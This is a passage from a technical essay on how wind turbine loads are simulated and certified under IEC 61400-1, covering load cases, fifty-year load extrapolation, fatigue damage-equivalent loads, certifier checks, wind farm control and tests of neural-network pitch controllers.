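| Power production with a fault | 2.1–2.4 | 741 | Grid loss, pitch failures, large yaw errors |
| Start-up | 3.1–3.3 | 35 | Starts in steady wind, in a gust and during a direction change |
| Normal shutdown | 4.1–4.2 | 21 | Stops in steady wind and in a gust |
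| Emergency stop | 5.1 | 36 | Stops in turbulent wind |
| Parked | 6.1–6.4 | 240 | Idling in ordinary winds and in storms |
| Parked with a fault | 7.1 | 96 | Locked rotor facing the wrong way |
| Transport, assembly, maintenance and repair | 8.1 | 12 | Maintenance with a locked rotor |

Hansen and colleagues count 1,880 result files and 259 hours of simulated time, but cases 1.1 and 1.2 use the same 216 runs, once for extreme loads and once for fatigue. Counting those runs only once leaves 1,664 runs and 223 hours, compared with about 175,000 hours in a twenty-year design life.

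In the 348 parked and maintenance runs the controller has little to do. It has much more to do in the extreme operating gust, which the standard defines by a formula. If V is the mean wind speed and V_g the size of the gust, the wind speed at time t is

u(t) = V − 0.37 · V_g · sin(3πt/T) · [1 − cos(2πt/T)], with T = 10.5 seconds

The wind first drops by about a quarter of V_g, then climbs to 0.74 V_g above its mean and drops again. The first drop makes the gust difficult for a controller working above rated wind speed, because the rotor slows and the controller turns the blades to catch more wind a few seconds before the peak arrives. The load depends on where the blades are at that moment, so Hansen and colleagues start the turbine at four different times relative to the gust and shut it down at six.

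Another case combines a rising wind with a change of direction. In Damiani and Davis's example, a wind of 11 metres per second turns by 65 degrees in about ten seconds. A large turbine's yaw motor is far too slow to follow, so the rotor meets the stronger wind at an angle and only the pitch motors can respond in time.

Grid loss removes the generator's resistance, so all of the wind's torque speeds up the rotor. The blades must turn out of the wind quickly, but the sudden loss of thrust makes the tower swing. Hansen and colleagues cut the grid connection ten seconds into each run and let the overspeed protection stop the turbine. If the controller has no such function, they force a shutdown when the rotor reaches its speed limit. The standard now separates control and protection less sharply. According to Windtech International, earlier editions treated them essentially as separate systems,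 while the fourth also allows a safety-oriented programmed control system.

In the pitch-fault cases, an actuator stops following the controller's commands. In one, all three blades turn at full speed towards their minimum angle, where they catch the most wind. A designer may omit this case by showing that a redundant safety system would either prevent the fault or detect it and stop the turbine immediately. In another, one blade stays at its minimum angle while the other two keep following commands, so the rotor carries an uneven load throughout each rotation.

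These faults can determine how strong a part has to be. Damiani and Davis list the largest and smallest values of eight blade-root loads for a 60-kilowatt example turbine. Eight of these sixteen values came from faults or grid loss during power production, and none came from normal operation. The proportion may be different for large pitch-controlled turbines, because the example turbine limits its power by letting the air flow separate from the blades.

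Fault cases also multiply quickly. For faults that end in a shutdown, Damiani and Davis combine four faults with twelve wind speeds, three yaw errors, two wind inclinations and twelve random winds, which makes 3,456 runs.

### One load case from wind to design load

Take normal power production at a mean wind speed of 12 metres per second. The engineer first needs a turbulent wind. One of the two options in the amendment gives its standard deviation as

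σ = I_ref · (0.75V + 5.6)

where V is in metres per second and I_ref depends on the turbulence category for which the manufacturer designs the turbine. For category B, I_ref is 0.14 and σ is about 2.0. The wind then spends roughly two-thirds of its time between 10 and 14 metres per second. On a turbine with a rated wind speed of 11.7, the controller will switch repeatedly between torque control and pitch control.

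The other option is to draw σ from a statistical distribution instead of fixing it. According to a note in the amendment, this is more robust where effects are nonlinear but usually gives less reliability against fatigue.

A program such as TurbSim then generates wind speeds across the whole rotor. It adds up waves of many frequencies, with strengths taken from a standard spectrum and starting points chosen at random. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so each seed gives a different sequence of gusts.

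Hansen and colleagues use six seeds for each of three yaw errors (−10, 0 and +10 degrees), which makes eighteen ten-minute runs at this wind speed. They also set one blade half a degree too low and another half a degree too high, and give the rotor a small mass imbalance, since no real rotor is perfectly balanced.

The engineer simulates the turbine and its controller in each wind and discards the start of the run, when the turbine is still settling. Damiani and Davis simulate 700 seconds and discard the first 100. NREL and Germanischer Lloyd allowed only ten seconds for settling in their comparison, which was too short. The engineer then takes the largest value of each load from the remaining ten minutes.

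The peaks from all the runs must then become one number, the characteristic load. As Damiani and Davis explain, the rule in the fourth edition depends on the case:

| Type of case | Characteristic load |
|---|---|
| Normal power production (1.1) | Load with a return period of fifty years, by extrapolation |
| Faults during production and emergency stops, in turbulent wind | Average of the larger half of the peaks, at the worst wind speed |
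| Other cases in turbulent wind | Average of all the peaks, at the worst wind speed |
| Prescribed gusts without turbulence | Largest load in any run |

Multiplying the characteristic load F by a partial safety factor γ_f gives the design load. The part is strong enough if

γ_n · γ_f · F ≤ R / γ_m

where R is its strength, γ_m allows for uncertainty about the material and γ_n for the consequences of a failure. In DTU's list, γ_f is 1.35 for events that engineers class as normal and 1.1 for abnormal ones. It is 1.25 for the extrapolated load and 1.5 for maintenance. The committee behind the fourth edition calibrated the factors and calculation rules together, aiming at an annual failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000.

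Computed loads are multiplied by 1.35 for normal events but only 1.1 for abnormal events, because those are rare, so the classification of an event can matter as much as its simulation. The third edition classified grid loss during a gust as abnormal. An amendment, IEC (2010), let designers instead simulate grid loss in turbulent wind twelve times, provided they treated it as a normal event and used the 1.35 factor.

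Averaging the peaks makes sense when they differ only because some seeds contain stronger gusts. It is less suitable for a controller that occasionally misbehaves. Suppose eleven runs of a fault case each give a peak of 10 and, in the twelfth, an odd sequence of pitch commands gives 16. The average of the six largest peaks is 11. An engineer who looks only at the final table could miss the bad run, so it helps to plot the individual peaks.

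The certifier DNV has a standard (2024) that supplements the fourth edition on calculating, post-processing and validating design loads, and provides a basis for reviewing them.

### A load that occurs once in fifty years

Fifty years contain about 2.63 million ten-minute periods. A load that the turbine exceeds once in fifty years, on average, therefore has a probability of 1/2,630,000, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, in any one of them. Nobody simulates millions of periods for every design. Engineers instead fit a probability distribution to the peaks they have and extend it. The probability of exceeding a load x in a random ten-minute period is

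P(F > x) = Σ p_j · P(F > x | V_j)

where p_j is the fraction of time with wind near speed V_j. The engineer looks for the x that makes the sum equal to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷.

For peaks, a common choice is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is approximately

P(F > x | V) ≈ exp[−(x − μ)/β]

Suppose the eighteen peaks of a blade-root moment at 12 metres per second average 10.0 meganewton-metres (MN·m), with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Gumbel parameters are then β = 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39 and μ = 10.0 − 0.58 × 0.39 = 9.77. If such winds blow a tenth of the time and other winds contribute nothing, the fifty-year load is

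x = 9.77 + 0.39 · ln(0.1 / 3.8 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 14.6 MN·m

With the safety factor of 1.25, the design load is 18.3 MN·m. The largest of the eighteen simulated peaks would probably be near 11, so about a quarter of the fifty-year load comes from extrapolating the fitted curve. If the standard deviation of the peaks were 0.6, the fifty-year load would rise to 15.6, and an error of that size would not be surprising with only eighteen runs. The standard also permits engineers to skip the fit by averaging the peaks at each wind speed and multiplying the largest average by 1.5.

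Extrapolation works if the rare peaks arise in the same way as the common ones, only with stronger gusts. A controller can make this assumption false. If it turned the blades in the wrong direction once in a thousand hours, the resulting peaks would belong to a different population, and three hours of ordinary runs would probably include none of them.

### The damage-equivalent load

Fatigue analysis uses the whole load history. A counting method called rainflow counting breaks the irregular history into cycles and sorts them by range, the difference between the highest and lowest load in a cycle. For many materials the number of cycles that a part survives falls steeply as the range S increases:

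N_f = C / Sᵐ

Engineers commonly use an exponent m of about 4 for welded steel and 10 for the composite material of blades. Under Miner's rule, each cycle uses up a fraction 1/N_f of the part's life. If a load history contains nᵢ cycles of range Sᵢ, the total damage is

D = Σ nᵢSᵢᵐ / C

and the part fails when D reaches 1. The damage-equivalent load (DEL) causes the same damage over a chosen number of cycles N, so setting N · DELᵐ / C equal to D gives the formula that CENELEC adopted with the amendment:

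DEL = (Σ nᵢSᵢᵐ / N)^(1/m)

Suppose a blade root goes through a million cycles of 1,000 kN·m and a thousand of 2,000 kN·m, with N set at 10 million.

| | Steel, m = 4 | Composite, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DEL of the small cycles alone | 562 kN·m | 794 kN·m |
| DEL with the thousand large cycles | 565 kN·m | 852 kN·m |
| Increase in DEL | 0.4% | 7% |
| Increase in damage | 1.6% | 102% |

Doubling the range multiplies the damage of a cycle by 2⁴ = 16 in steel and by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the composite. In the blade, the thousand large cycles therefore do slightly more damage than the million small ones. A 7 percent increase in the blade's DEL roughly doubles the damage and halves the fatigue life. Occasional erratic pitch action that hardly affects a steel tower can therefore do substantial damage to the blades.

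A short simulation can easily miss such events. For each wind speed, Hansen and colleagues count the cycles in three hours of normal operation and scale them up to the time the turbine will spend in that wind. If the turbine spends a tenth of twenty years there, the three hours represent about 17,500 hours, and each cycle is counted about 5,800 times. A thousand large cycles spread at random over that period would occur once every 17.5 hours on average, so a three-hour simulation would contain none of them about five times in six. If one did appear, the calculation would count it as 5,800 cycles and overstate the damage.

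Designers also have to estimate how often other events and conditions occur. DTU's fatigue calculation includes 1,000 start-ups a year at the lowest operating wind speed, 50 at rated wind speed and 50 at the highest operating wind speed, with the same numbers of shutdowns. It also includes 50 hours a year with a yaw error of 20 degrees, and assumes that the turbine idles 2.5 percent of the time. These figures depend partly on how often the controller stops and restarts the turbine.

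The amendment's shorter procedure for controller updates uses the same quantities. The manufacturer simulates all the mandatory load cases with the new controller and compares the results with the reference loads from the original detailed check of the structure. For fatigue, the comparison can use DELs. The reference loads stay the same for every update, so a series of small increases cannot pass unnoticed, as it could if each version were compared only with the previous one.

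### What a finite list assumes

A list of load cases is good evidence only if engineers know which situations are severe, and much of that knowledge comes from experience with conventional controllers. Hansen and colleagues simulate the gust with a direction change only at rated wind speed and 2 metres per second on either side, because they expect the largest blade deflections and bending moments there. This is sensible when thrust peaks at rated wind speed, but ROSCO can limit that peak, and the worst wind speed for the gust may then be one they don't test.

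Designers can extend the list, and DTU tells users in its report to add cases for faults in particular sensors and actuators. Engineers find these faults with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list possible faults and rate how severe, likely and detectable each one is. Experience still matters. Damiani and Davis report that designers of small turbines want more advice on which cases are critical, and call such advice essential for a new configuration.

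The list also assumes that the turbine behaves between the tested points much as it does at them. DTU tests normal operation at 14 and 16 metres per second but not at 15. For a conventional pitch controller, engineers have a good reason to accept this. Let e again be the rotor's excess speed, J its inertia and k the torque that the rotor loses for each unit of blade pitch. Near a steady operating point with constant generator torque, a PI controller gives

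J·e″ + k·K_P·e′ + k·K_I·e = 0

This equation has the same form as that of a damped mass on a spring. The speed error oscillates at a natural frequency of √(k·K_I/J) and dies away with a damping ratio of (K_P/2)·√(k/(J·K_I)). As the wind strengthens, k can grow several times over, so with fixed gains a controller that worked smoothly at 13 metres per second could react too strongly at 24. Engineers therefore scale both gains by 1/k, which is called gain scheduling and ideally keeps the frequency and damping ratio the same at every wind speed. If the table is wrong at 15 metres per second, so that k is 10 percent higher than the gains allow for, both quantities rise by only about 5 percent.

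Stability margins measure how much error the loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which the turbine's response to pitch could increase before oscillations began to grow. The phase margin measures how much extra delay the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. A phase margin of 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians, in a loop whose critical frequency is 0.6 radians per second allows an extra delay of 1.05/0.6, or about 1.7 seconds. If the gain margin is 2 at both 14 and 16 metres per second, and the turbine's response changes by perhaps 15 percent between them, the loop is very unlikely to become unstable at 15 metres per second. A neural network has no table of gains to inspect and usually comes without such margins.

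Even for a conventional controller, the argument holds only for small movements around a steady state. Pitch motors have a maximum speed, the controller changes mode at rated wind speed, and starts and stops follow a sequence of separate steps. If a gust pushes the rotor to 99 percent of its speed limit, the turbine keeps running, but at 101 percent it shuts down, which puts quite different loads on the tower. The grid-loss case with a gust reflects this difficulty. Hansen and colleagues simulate it in nine runs, near rated wind speed and at the highest operating wind speed, with the connection cut at three different moments. These runs sample the most abrupt behaviour but don't cover every possible timing.

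## What the outside certifier checks

A type certificate covers a turbine model, not the individual machines built from it. A separate project certificate covers the turbines at a particular site. IEC's *Wind turbines* (2010) set out the rules for both until August 2018, when the IEC withdrew it in favour of IECRE, its certification system for renewable energy equipment. The IECRE document for turbine types is OD-501. DNV certifies under OD-501 and under its own scheme, DNV-SE-0441.

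The schemes require much the same work. TÜV Rheinland's *Wind turbine certifications for types and components* lists five mandatory modules, and TÜV NORD's *Type and Component Certification* describes DNV's scheme as similar to the IEC's. Germanischer Lloyd's *Guideline for the Certification of Wind Turbines* (2010) gives a detailed public account of what the certifier reads and computes in the modules. DNV GL replaced it from 2016 with revised and expanded documents, so individual requirements may have changed. The table matches the guideline's tasks to the five modules.

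| Module | What the manufacturer supplies | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis | Wind class, load case definitions, control and safety concepts | Assesses these first, because all later calculations use them |
| Design evaluation | Load and strength calculations, drawings, manuals, the controller in some form | Examines the calculations, computes loads, witnesses the commissioning of an early turbine |
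| Type testing | A prototype, a test plan, measurement reports | Agrees the plan, assesses the reports and their comparison with the design |
| Manufacturing | Production documents and a quality management system | Visits the workshops once and makes random checks |
| Final evaluation | Nothing new | Checks that all the reports are complete and consistent |

### Which controller the certifier simulates

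Whether the certifier runs its own load simulation depends on the stage of certification. For a prototype, Germanischer Lloyd made only a plausibility check. It compared the loads at the blade root, hub and tower top with those of turbines of similar size, and extrapolated if the new turbine was larger. A full examination would have been of little use, because the manufacturer could still change the controller during the trial as long as the loads did not change appreciably. The manufacturer could make such changes for two years or the equivalent of 4,000 hours at full power, whichever came first.

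*Recommendations for certification and standardisation of Wind Farm Control* (Manjock, Canet and colleagues, 2022) also includes an independent load calculation in the assessment for a full type certificate. The certifier therefore needs the controller as well as the turbine's properties, and Germanischer Lloyd offered manufacturers two ways to supply the controller.

In the first approach, the manufacturer drew the controller as a diagram of connected blocks and gave the equations, time step and starting state of each block. The certifier wrote its own version of the controller from these documents and ran it in parallel with the manufacturer's calculation to expose programming errors, such as wrong parameters or units, and gaps in the documents.

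The second route was to submit the program itself, as a compiled library, an executable file or software running on the turbine's own control hardware. The certifier connected it to its load simulation and could change the parameters through an external file. Because this route skipped the rewrite, the manufacturer had to document how it developed and tested the software, and the certifier inspected selected tests. Neither route required the manufacturer to hand over its source code, although the second allowed an inspection of the software.

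A certifier can rewrite the controller from the manufacturer's documents or load the manufacturer's compiled library, and the two routes catch different mistakes. Suppose the documents give a pitch gain in radians, but the program reads it as degrees. The blades will then respond 57 times too strongly or too weakly. A certifier who rewrites the controller will get different loads from the manufacturer's and ask why, while one who loads the library will reproduce the manufacturer's loads, including the mistake. But the library is the program the manufacturer tested, and a rewritten controller may be a poor copy, as Germanischer Lloyd found when it imitated NREL's supposed PID controller in 2005.

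A manufacturer that submitted a description also had to include sensor and actuator delays and signal noise in its turbine simulation. It documented these assumptions so that engineers could later compare them with the prototype. In the NREL comparison, such a check might have revealed that the ADAMS pitch actuator was slow.

The simulated controller must also match the one on the turbine. The manufacturer had to show how it transferred the software from the load calculation to the industrial computer in the tower or nacelle, whether by compiling it automatically or reprogramming it by hand. If the manufacturer supplied the program itself, tests during the transfer could include step changes, noisy sensors, broken communication links and failed actuators. If some hardware was not yet available, the certifier could finish the design evaluation and postpone those tests until the prototype measurements.

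### Control and protection

DNV (2016) sets minimum requirements for control and protection systems in a separate standard, DNV-ST-0438, which it amended in 2021. Manjock and colleagues describe the protection system as independent of operational control and connected directly to its own sensors, such as an overspeed detector.

Germanischer Lloyd's rules for rotor speed show how the two divide the work:

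- Above the normal operating range, the controller slows the rotor.
- At the cut-out speed, the controller shuts the turbine down. It may restart automatically, but no more than three times in 24 hours.
- At the activation speed, the safety system stops the turbine regardless of what the controller commands. A qualified person must then deal with the cause before the turbine may run again.
- The rotor must never exceed the maximum overspeed, even briefly.

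These limits also determine what the designer has to simulate. Germanischer Lloyd's rules on protection were meant to keep the turbine within the conditions that the load calculation assumed. If no protection function covered a fault, the designer had to include that fault in the load analysis. If the controller turned each blade separately to reduce loads, or used load sensors as an input, the manufacturer also had to examine every system involved for possible failures and derive fault cases from them.

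No single failure was allowed to disable protection. The turbine needed two independent braking systems, and if one failed just as the grid disconnected, the other still had to keep the rotor below its maximum overspeed. Designers did not have to consider two independent components failing at once, but they had to treat components that depended on each other as one.

Germanischer Lloyd used the performance levels in ISO 13849-1, a general machinery safety standard, for the reliability of each protection function. The levels run from a to e, and Germanischer Lloyd recommended at least level d. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. At the upper end of that range, a function has about a 0.9 percent chance of failing dangerously in a year.

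Such a failure does harm only if the turbine needs the function before someone discovers the fault. If λ is the failure rate, T the time between tests and d the number of times a year that the turbine needs the function, the yearly probability of needing it while it is broken is, for small d,

P ≈ d · λT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, tests are yearly and an overspeed occurs once in ten years, P is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Weekly tests reduce it to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Where continuous monitoring was impossible, Germanischer Lloyd required automatic tests of the stored energy for the brakes at least once a week.

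If the controller let the rotor overspeed every month, an overspeed would follow most of the protection system's dangerous failures before the yearly test found them, and P would rise to about 0.8 percent with the same protection hardware. A plan that relies on the protection system to contain a learned controller therefore can't use the performance level to justify a controller that often lets the rotor overspeed.

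### Trying the functions on a real turbine

The certifier requires more than a diagram as evidence that the protection functions work. Germanischer Lloyd required tests on a prototype, which an accredited test institute either carried out or witnessed. In the table, strong wind means at least 80 percent of the rated wind speed.

| Test | Required runs |
|---|---|
| Overspeed that triggers the safety system | 2 in strong wind |
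| Emergency stop button during production | 2 |
| Braking with one aerodynamic brake out of action | 2 in weaker wind and 2 in strong wind |
| Start-up | 2 in weaker wind and 2 in strong wind |
| Braking after grid failure | 2 in weaker wind and 2 in strong wind |
| Automatic operation | 2 below rated wind speed and 2 at or above it, about two minutes each |

In each run, the engineers recorded wind speed, rotor speed, power, blade angle and the bending moments at the blade root. They also measured the turbine's natural frequencies, which the designer had assumed in the simulation.

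These runs are good evidence that a function exists and is wired correctly, but weak evidence of how the controller behaves in general, since the tests of automatic operation last only about eight minutes in total. The guideline also let the certifier waive the strong-wind test with a failed aerodynamic brake for turbines that pitch the whole blade, as most large modern machines do. No prototype campaign encounters every operating condition, although TÜV NORD's *Type Certification of Wind Turbines* (2018) describes type testing as a way to verify correct and safe functioning in all of them.

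### Comparing predicted with measured loads

The load measurements last much longer and are a mandatory part of type certification. Engineers follow IEC 61400-13, the standard for measuring mechanical loads on wind turbines. They fix strain gauges to parts such as the blade roots and tower, calibrate them, and record loads together with the wind and the turbine's operating state. They sort the ten-minute records by wind speed and turbulence, simulate the same conditions, and compare the simulated loads with the measured ones. This comparison is the validation step of the whole chain, and the first step that can reveal an error shared by the manufacturer's simulation code and the certifier's.

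An instrument mast measures the wind at only a few points, so the engineers cannot reproduce every gust that struck the rotor. They instead compare averages, peaks and damage-equivalent loads over many records. If individual records scatter by about 10 percent, as simulated ones did in the European project on eight codes, the average of 25 records scatters by about 2 percent and the average of three by about 6 percent. Engineers can soon collect 25 records in ordinary winds, but they may wait months for a handful near the highest operating wind speed, where the demands on the controller are greatest.

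Even when loads agree closely, the estimate of fatigue damage can be seriously wrong. If the code computes a damage-equivalent load 5 percent too low for a composite blade with a fatigue exponent of 10, the real damage is (1/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.67, times the prediction.

Extreme loads are harder to check against measurements. A six-month campaign has only about a 1 percent chance of including a load that occurs once in fifty years. Engineers can disconnect the generator on purpose, but they cannot make a gust of the prescribed shape arrive at the same moment, and nobody would deliberately turn all three blades into a storm at full speed. The designer therefore relies on the simulation in rare conditions where it has not been checked against measurements. The codes in the European project were much less accurate for some extreme loads than for blade fatigue, so good agreement in ordinary wind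 does not show that a simulation predicts extreme loads well.

Safe operation of the prototype isn't enough evidence either. Manjock and colleagues give the industry's target as an annual failure probability of 10⁻⁴, lower than the 5 × 10⁻⁴ underlying the fourth edition of IEC 61400-1. A turbine with a failure probability a hundred times the industry's target would still have a 99% chance of surviving a year of testing.

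The measurements are also valid only for the turbine the engineers measured. The manufacturer had to declare that the prototype, including its controller, matched the certified design as closely as possible, and had to report any differences.

### What a software change triggers

Inspectors check a blade factory because one blade can differ from the next, but copies of software are identical. The danger with software is that a turbine runs the wrong version or parameter file. Germanischer Lloyd required manufacturers to number the versions of the controller, its parameters and the software in its subsystems, and to record which towers and blades each version could run with. An inspector could read the installed version at the turbine.

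If the manufacturer changed a control or protection function that the load calculation relied on, it had to have the affected parts certified again. The certifier could also require new load calculations and strength checks. Other changes could stay under the existing certificate if they fell into a class that the manufacturer and certifier had agreed on beforehand. The IEC's recent amendment takes a similar approach, with a shorter procedure for controller updates.

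The statement on prototype testing also lapsed if the manufacturer, without the certifier's consent, changed components that affected the measured quantities. New software for the power electronics between generator and grid could require new electrical measurements even if no mechanical part had changed.

A full type certificate lasted five years. Every year the manufacturer submitted lists of design changes, installed turbines and damage to important parts. A provisional certificate could leave some questions open, provided they did not directly concern safety. It lasted only a year and required quarterly reports on newly installed turbines.

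The process is weakest at the first step, when someone decides whether a change affects loads. An engineer may regard a revised filter on the rotor-speed signal as routine maintenance, although it delays the pitch command and so reduces the stability margin. The agreed classes help only if someone notices such a connection. The process also depends on a person deciding to make each change and giving it a number.

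### How independent the certifier is

As a formal safeguard, certifiers need accreditation. DNV's *Wind turbine type certification* reports that the company holds its accreditation from the German body DAkkS. To issue certificates under OD-501, a certifier must satisfy ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for organisations that certify products, and the IECRE's own rules. Casey's *WindGuard Certification receives IECRE approval for type certification* reports that the approval made WindGuard one of only ten companies worldwide that could issue these certificates.

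The market is small and its roles overlap. The certifier's customer is usually the manufacturer, as DNV notes in its description of DNV-SE-0441. DNV GL's *Overview of offshore wind standards and certification requirements in selected countries* (2020) lists certification bodies among the organisations that write technical standards, and describes DNV GL as a provider of classification, certification and advice. DNV also sells Bladed, which manufacturers use to compute the loads that certifiers examine. This overlap doesn't prove that any certificate is unsound, and few people understand turbine loads well enough to judge them. But a manufacturer unhappy with DNV may go to TÜV NORD and have different people certify it under the same DNV scheme.

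The technical overlap probably matters more than the commercial one. The certifier's load calculation generally starts from the manufacturer's blade data, masses and stiffnesses, and may use the manufacturer's compiled controller. The certifier's code, like the manufacturer's, probably computes the air forces with blade element momentum theory. Any mistake in the shared data, controller or theory is part of the shared error c and cancels when the two results are compared, as a mistake in NREL's turbine files would have done in 2005.

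The certifier's distinctive contribution is experience with other companies' turbines. An engineer who has seen the loads of thirty similar machines will notice if a new turbine's tower loads look too low, even when both codes agree on them. This experience provides independent evidence, though it is strongest for designs that resemble earlier ones. A certifier also catches missing load cases, inconsistent documents and optimistic assumptions that the design team has stopped noticing. The certifier depends on strain gauges to find errors in the physics that both codes share.

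### Turbines that work as a group

Wind farm control is a hard case for these arrangements because it uses certified turbines in ways their designers did not plan for. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air, which reduces the power of the turbines behind it. In wake steering, the controller turns an upwind turbine out of line with the wind to push its wake aside. In derating, also called axial induction control, it makes the upwind turbine capture less power, which leaves more wind for the others. Either method may increase the farm's total output, but it also changes the loads on the turbines.

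FarmConners, a European research project, studied how certifiers should deal with this. For its report, Manjock and colleagues simulated three reference turbines with two aeroelastic codes. When the 10-megawatt turbine pointed as much as 30 degrees away from the wind, extreme loads on rotor and nacelle components rose by 10 to 40 percent. The largest increases came above rated wind speed and at angles beyond 20 degrees.

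In simulations of the Lillgrund offshore wind farm, wake steering raised power by about 7 percent, but it also raised damage-equivalent loads by up to 30 percent at the blade roots and 20 percent at the tower bottoms. With the usual fatigue exponents of 10 for blades and 4 for towers, damage would accumulate almost fourteen times as fast in the worst-affected blades and about twice as fast in the worst-affected towers. Whether a turbine can withstand this depends on how far its ordinary loads are below its design loads.

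Tests at a small wind farm in northern France between 2016 and 2021 agreed with the simulations, at least on the direction of the effects. Moderate wake steering increased power, but it could also increase blade loads, depending on which way the turbine turned. Derating reduced the blade loads on the downwind turbine but did not noticeably increase power.

Manjock and colleagues suggest running the existing load cases with farm control switched on and off, rather than creating a new list. For example, designers would also simulate a gust with a direction change hitting a turbine that already faces 20 degrees away from the wind. They would add faults in the farm controller and its communication links. They would also test the wind vane up to the largest planned angle between the rotor and the wind, since a vane behind an angled rotor may give a false reading. If the farm controller fails,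 each turbine must be able to return to normal operation, and its own hard-wired safety chain keeps priority throughout.

The number of simulations grows quickly because every turbine in a farm has its own pattern of wakes. Manjock and colleagues recommend fast farm-level models for finding the most heavily loaded turbines, which engineers then simulate with a full aeroelastic code. They don't consider the fast models accurate enough to supply the design loads directly.

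Windtech International reports that DNV GL added wind farm control to DNVGL-SE-0190, its project certification scheme. Manjock and colleagues describe how the scheme handles unvalidated models. The certifier first checks them only for plausibility and issues a conditional assessment. The operator then measures wind and loads during the first years of commercial operation and reports every year. If the measurements confirm the models, the certifier removes the condition. If the models underestimated the loads, engineers recalculate the loads from the measurements, and the operator limits the turbines' output so that they still reach their planned lifetime.

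This is a reasonable trade-off for fatigue, because fatigue damage takes years to build up. Suppose a tower designed to last 20 years accumulates damage twice as fast as predicted, and the operator discovers this after one year. The tower has used two years of its life instead of one. For the remaining 19 years, it must accumulate damage about 5 percent more slowly than originally planned, which modest restrictions could achieve. But a blade that suffered fourteen times the planned damage would have used 70 percent of its life in that first year, too much for modest restrictions to make up. The procedure gives even less protection against extreme loads, because an underestimate might only become clear when a part breaks, so the simulations of those loads have to be good enough before the farm starts.

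A manufacturer can also take a risk-based route, in which engineers list the ways a new technology could fail and agree with the certifier how to deal with each. More generally, DNV GL accepts departures from its standards if the applicant can demonstrate equivalent safety and reliability. In principle this allows unusual controllers, but the applicant has to work out how to demonstrate that equivalence.

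Manjock and colleagues think it is hardly possible to certify definitively that a farm controller will comply with the grid operator's rules on voltage, frequency and behaviour during faults if it uses artificial intelligence or keeps adapting to data. The response of such a controller depends on everything it has learned as well as on the present situation. This argument is persuasive for a controller that goes on learning after certification, but they apply it too broadly, to artificial intelligence and data-driven methods in general. A network with frozen weights has a fixed response, which a certifier can test like that of any other compiled controller.

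## Putting a learned controller through the chain

Suppose a manufacturer keeps its physical simulation code, trains a neural network to replace part of the controller and freezes the weights. Engineers can still carry out every check described so far. How much those checks prove depends first on how much control authority the network has.

### Three jobs for a network

A network may replace the PI rule and command the blade pitch or generator torque directly. Only limits on range and speed are then applied to its output before it reaches the actuators.

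The network may instead adjust the gains of a conventional controller. Engineers can predict more about this arrangement because they still know the form of the control rule. The earlier pitch loop had a damping ratio of (K_P/2)·√(k/(J·K_I)). Suppose the normal gains make that 0.7 and the network may at most double or halve each gain. The worst combination is half the K_P with twice the K_I, which gives 0.7 × 0.5/√2, or about 0.25. The rotor speed would swing several times before settling, but the swings would die away. This holds only if the gains change slowly. A network that switched them in time with the swings could make the swings grow, so the designer must also limit how fast the gains may change.

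*A reinforcement-learning approach for individual pitch control*, by Coquelet, Bricteux and colleagues, mentions two earlier projects of this cautious kind. Mulders used Bayesian optimisation to tune a conventional pitch controller, and Collet used data on wind conditions to choose between controllers.

A network may also set targets for a whole farm, such as a yaw angle and a power limit for each turbine. The turbines' own controllers follow these targets, and their protection systems work as before. A bad target can still increase loads considerably, as the FarmConners simulations of wake steering showed.

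### Networks that command the blades

The 2022 results from Schena and colleagues look less impressive in detail. Near rated wind speed, their network controlled both pitch and torque and produced 22 percent more power than a PI controller, but the reward in that run did not include loads. In a separate run that rewarded low loads, the network, which had 6,750 parameters, roughly halved the main force on the rotor but lost almost a third of the power. A linear rule with only four coefficients, found by Bayesian optimisation, cut the same force by more than 70 percent for about the same loss of power. The network trained for only 40 episodes of 100 seconds, so more training might have helped it.

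Coquelet and colleagues gave their network a narrower task. Wind is usually stronger at the top of the rotor than at the bottom, so the load on each blade rises and falls once per rotation. Individual pitch control reduces this variation by adjusting each blade's angle separately as the rotor turns. The network set only the size and timing of a smooth pitch oscillation, which was the same for all three blades, while a conventional controller set the average blade angle.

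The network was trained with blade element momentum theory and no turbulence, then tested in a large eddy simulation, which is far more detailed and computes the larger swirls in the air directly. It was compared with ordinary collective pitch control and a standard individual pitch controller built from two PI loops.

At turbulence levels up to 10 percent (the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean), the learned and the standard individual controller reduced blade fatigue about equally. Each lowered the damage-equivalent load by roughly 0.8 MN·m in a mean wind of 10 metres per second and by 1 MN·m at 15. The learned controller also moved the blades more gently, though at 10 metres per second the turbine produced about 1 percent less power with it than with the standard one. It also reduced blade loads on a turbine facing 20 degrees away from the wind, a condition not included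 in its training.

At 14 percent turbulence, the network did worse than the standard controller. Coquelet and colleagues suggest three possible causes: slow sensing, the lack of turbulence in training, and the restriction to one oscillation for all the blades. This result is the most relevant one for certification, because the IEC formula for turbulence category B gives about 16 percent turbulence at a wind speed of 15 metres per second and 18 percent at 10. None of the network's tests used an incoming wind that turbulent, and the 14 percent test came closest.

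Didier, Laghrouche and Depernet, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization-Based Pitch Control for Floating Offshore Wind Turbines*, took their controller as far as a physical experiment. Their network commanded the collective blade angle of a 5-megawatt floating turbine above rated wind speed. It received the generator speed and its error, the platform's tilt and rate of tilting, and its own previous command. They trained it in OpenFAST under one set of conditions, with a mean wind of 18 metres per second and waves about 1.3 metres high. Training produced the best version after 138 ten-minute episodes, or 23 hours of simulated operation.

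They then tested it on a 1:32 scale model in a wave basin at Centrale Nantes in France and compared it with a gain-scheduled PI controller. Each test represented about 79 minutes at full scale. The significant wave height was 7 metres in the two tests with weaker wind and 3.5 metres in the third.

| Mean wind | Generator-speed error, network | Generator-speed error, PI | Fore-aft fatigue load at the tower base, network against PI |
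|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 2.7 rad/s | 8.2 rad/s | +19% |
| 20 m/s | 1.7 rad/s | 8.6 rad/s | +27% |
| 30 m/s | 2.8 rad/s | 8.8 rad/s | +54% |

The errors are root-mean-square values around a rated speed of 122.9 radians per second. In wind of 30 metres per second, the network let the generator run consistently above its rated speed. Didier and colleagues think this may be because the wind in training never exceeded 25.32 metres per second. The turbine would normally shut down at 25 metres per second, so this failure lies outside ordinary production.

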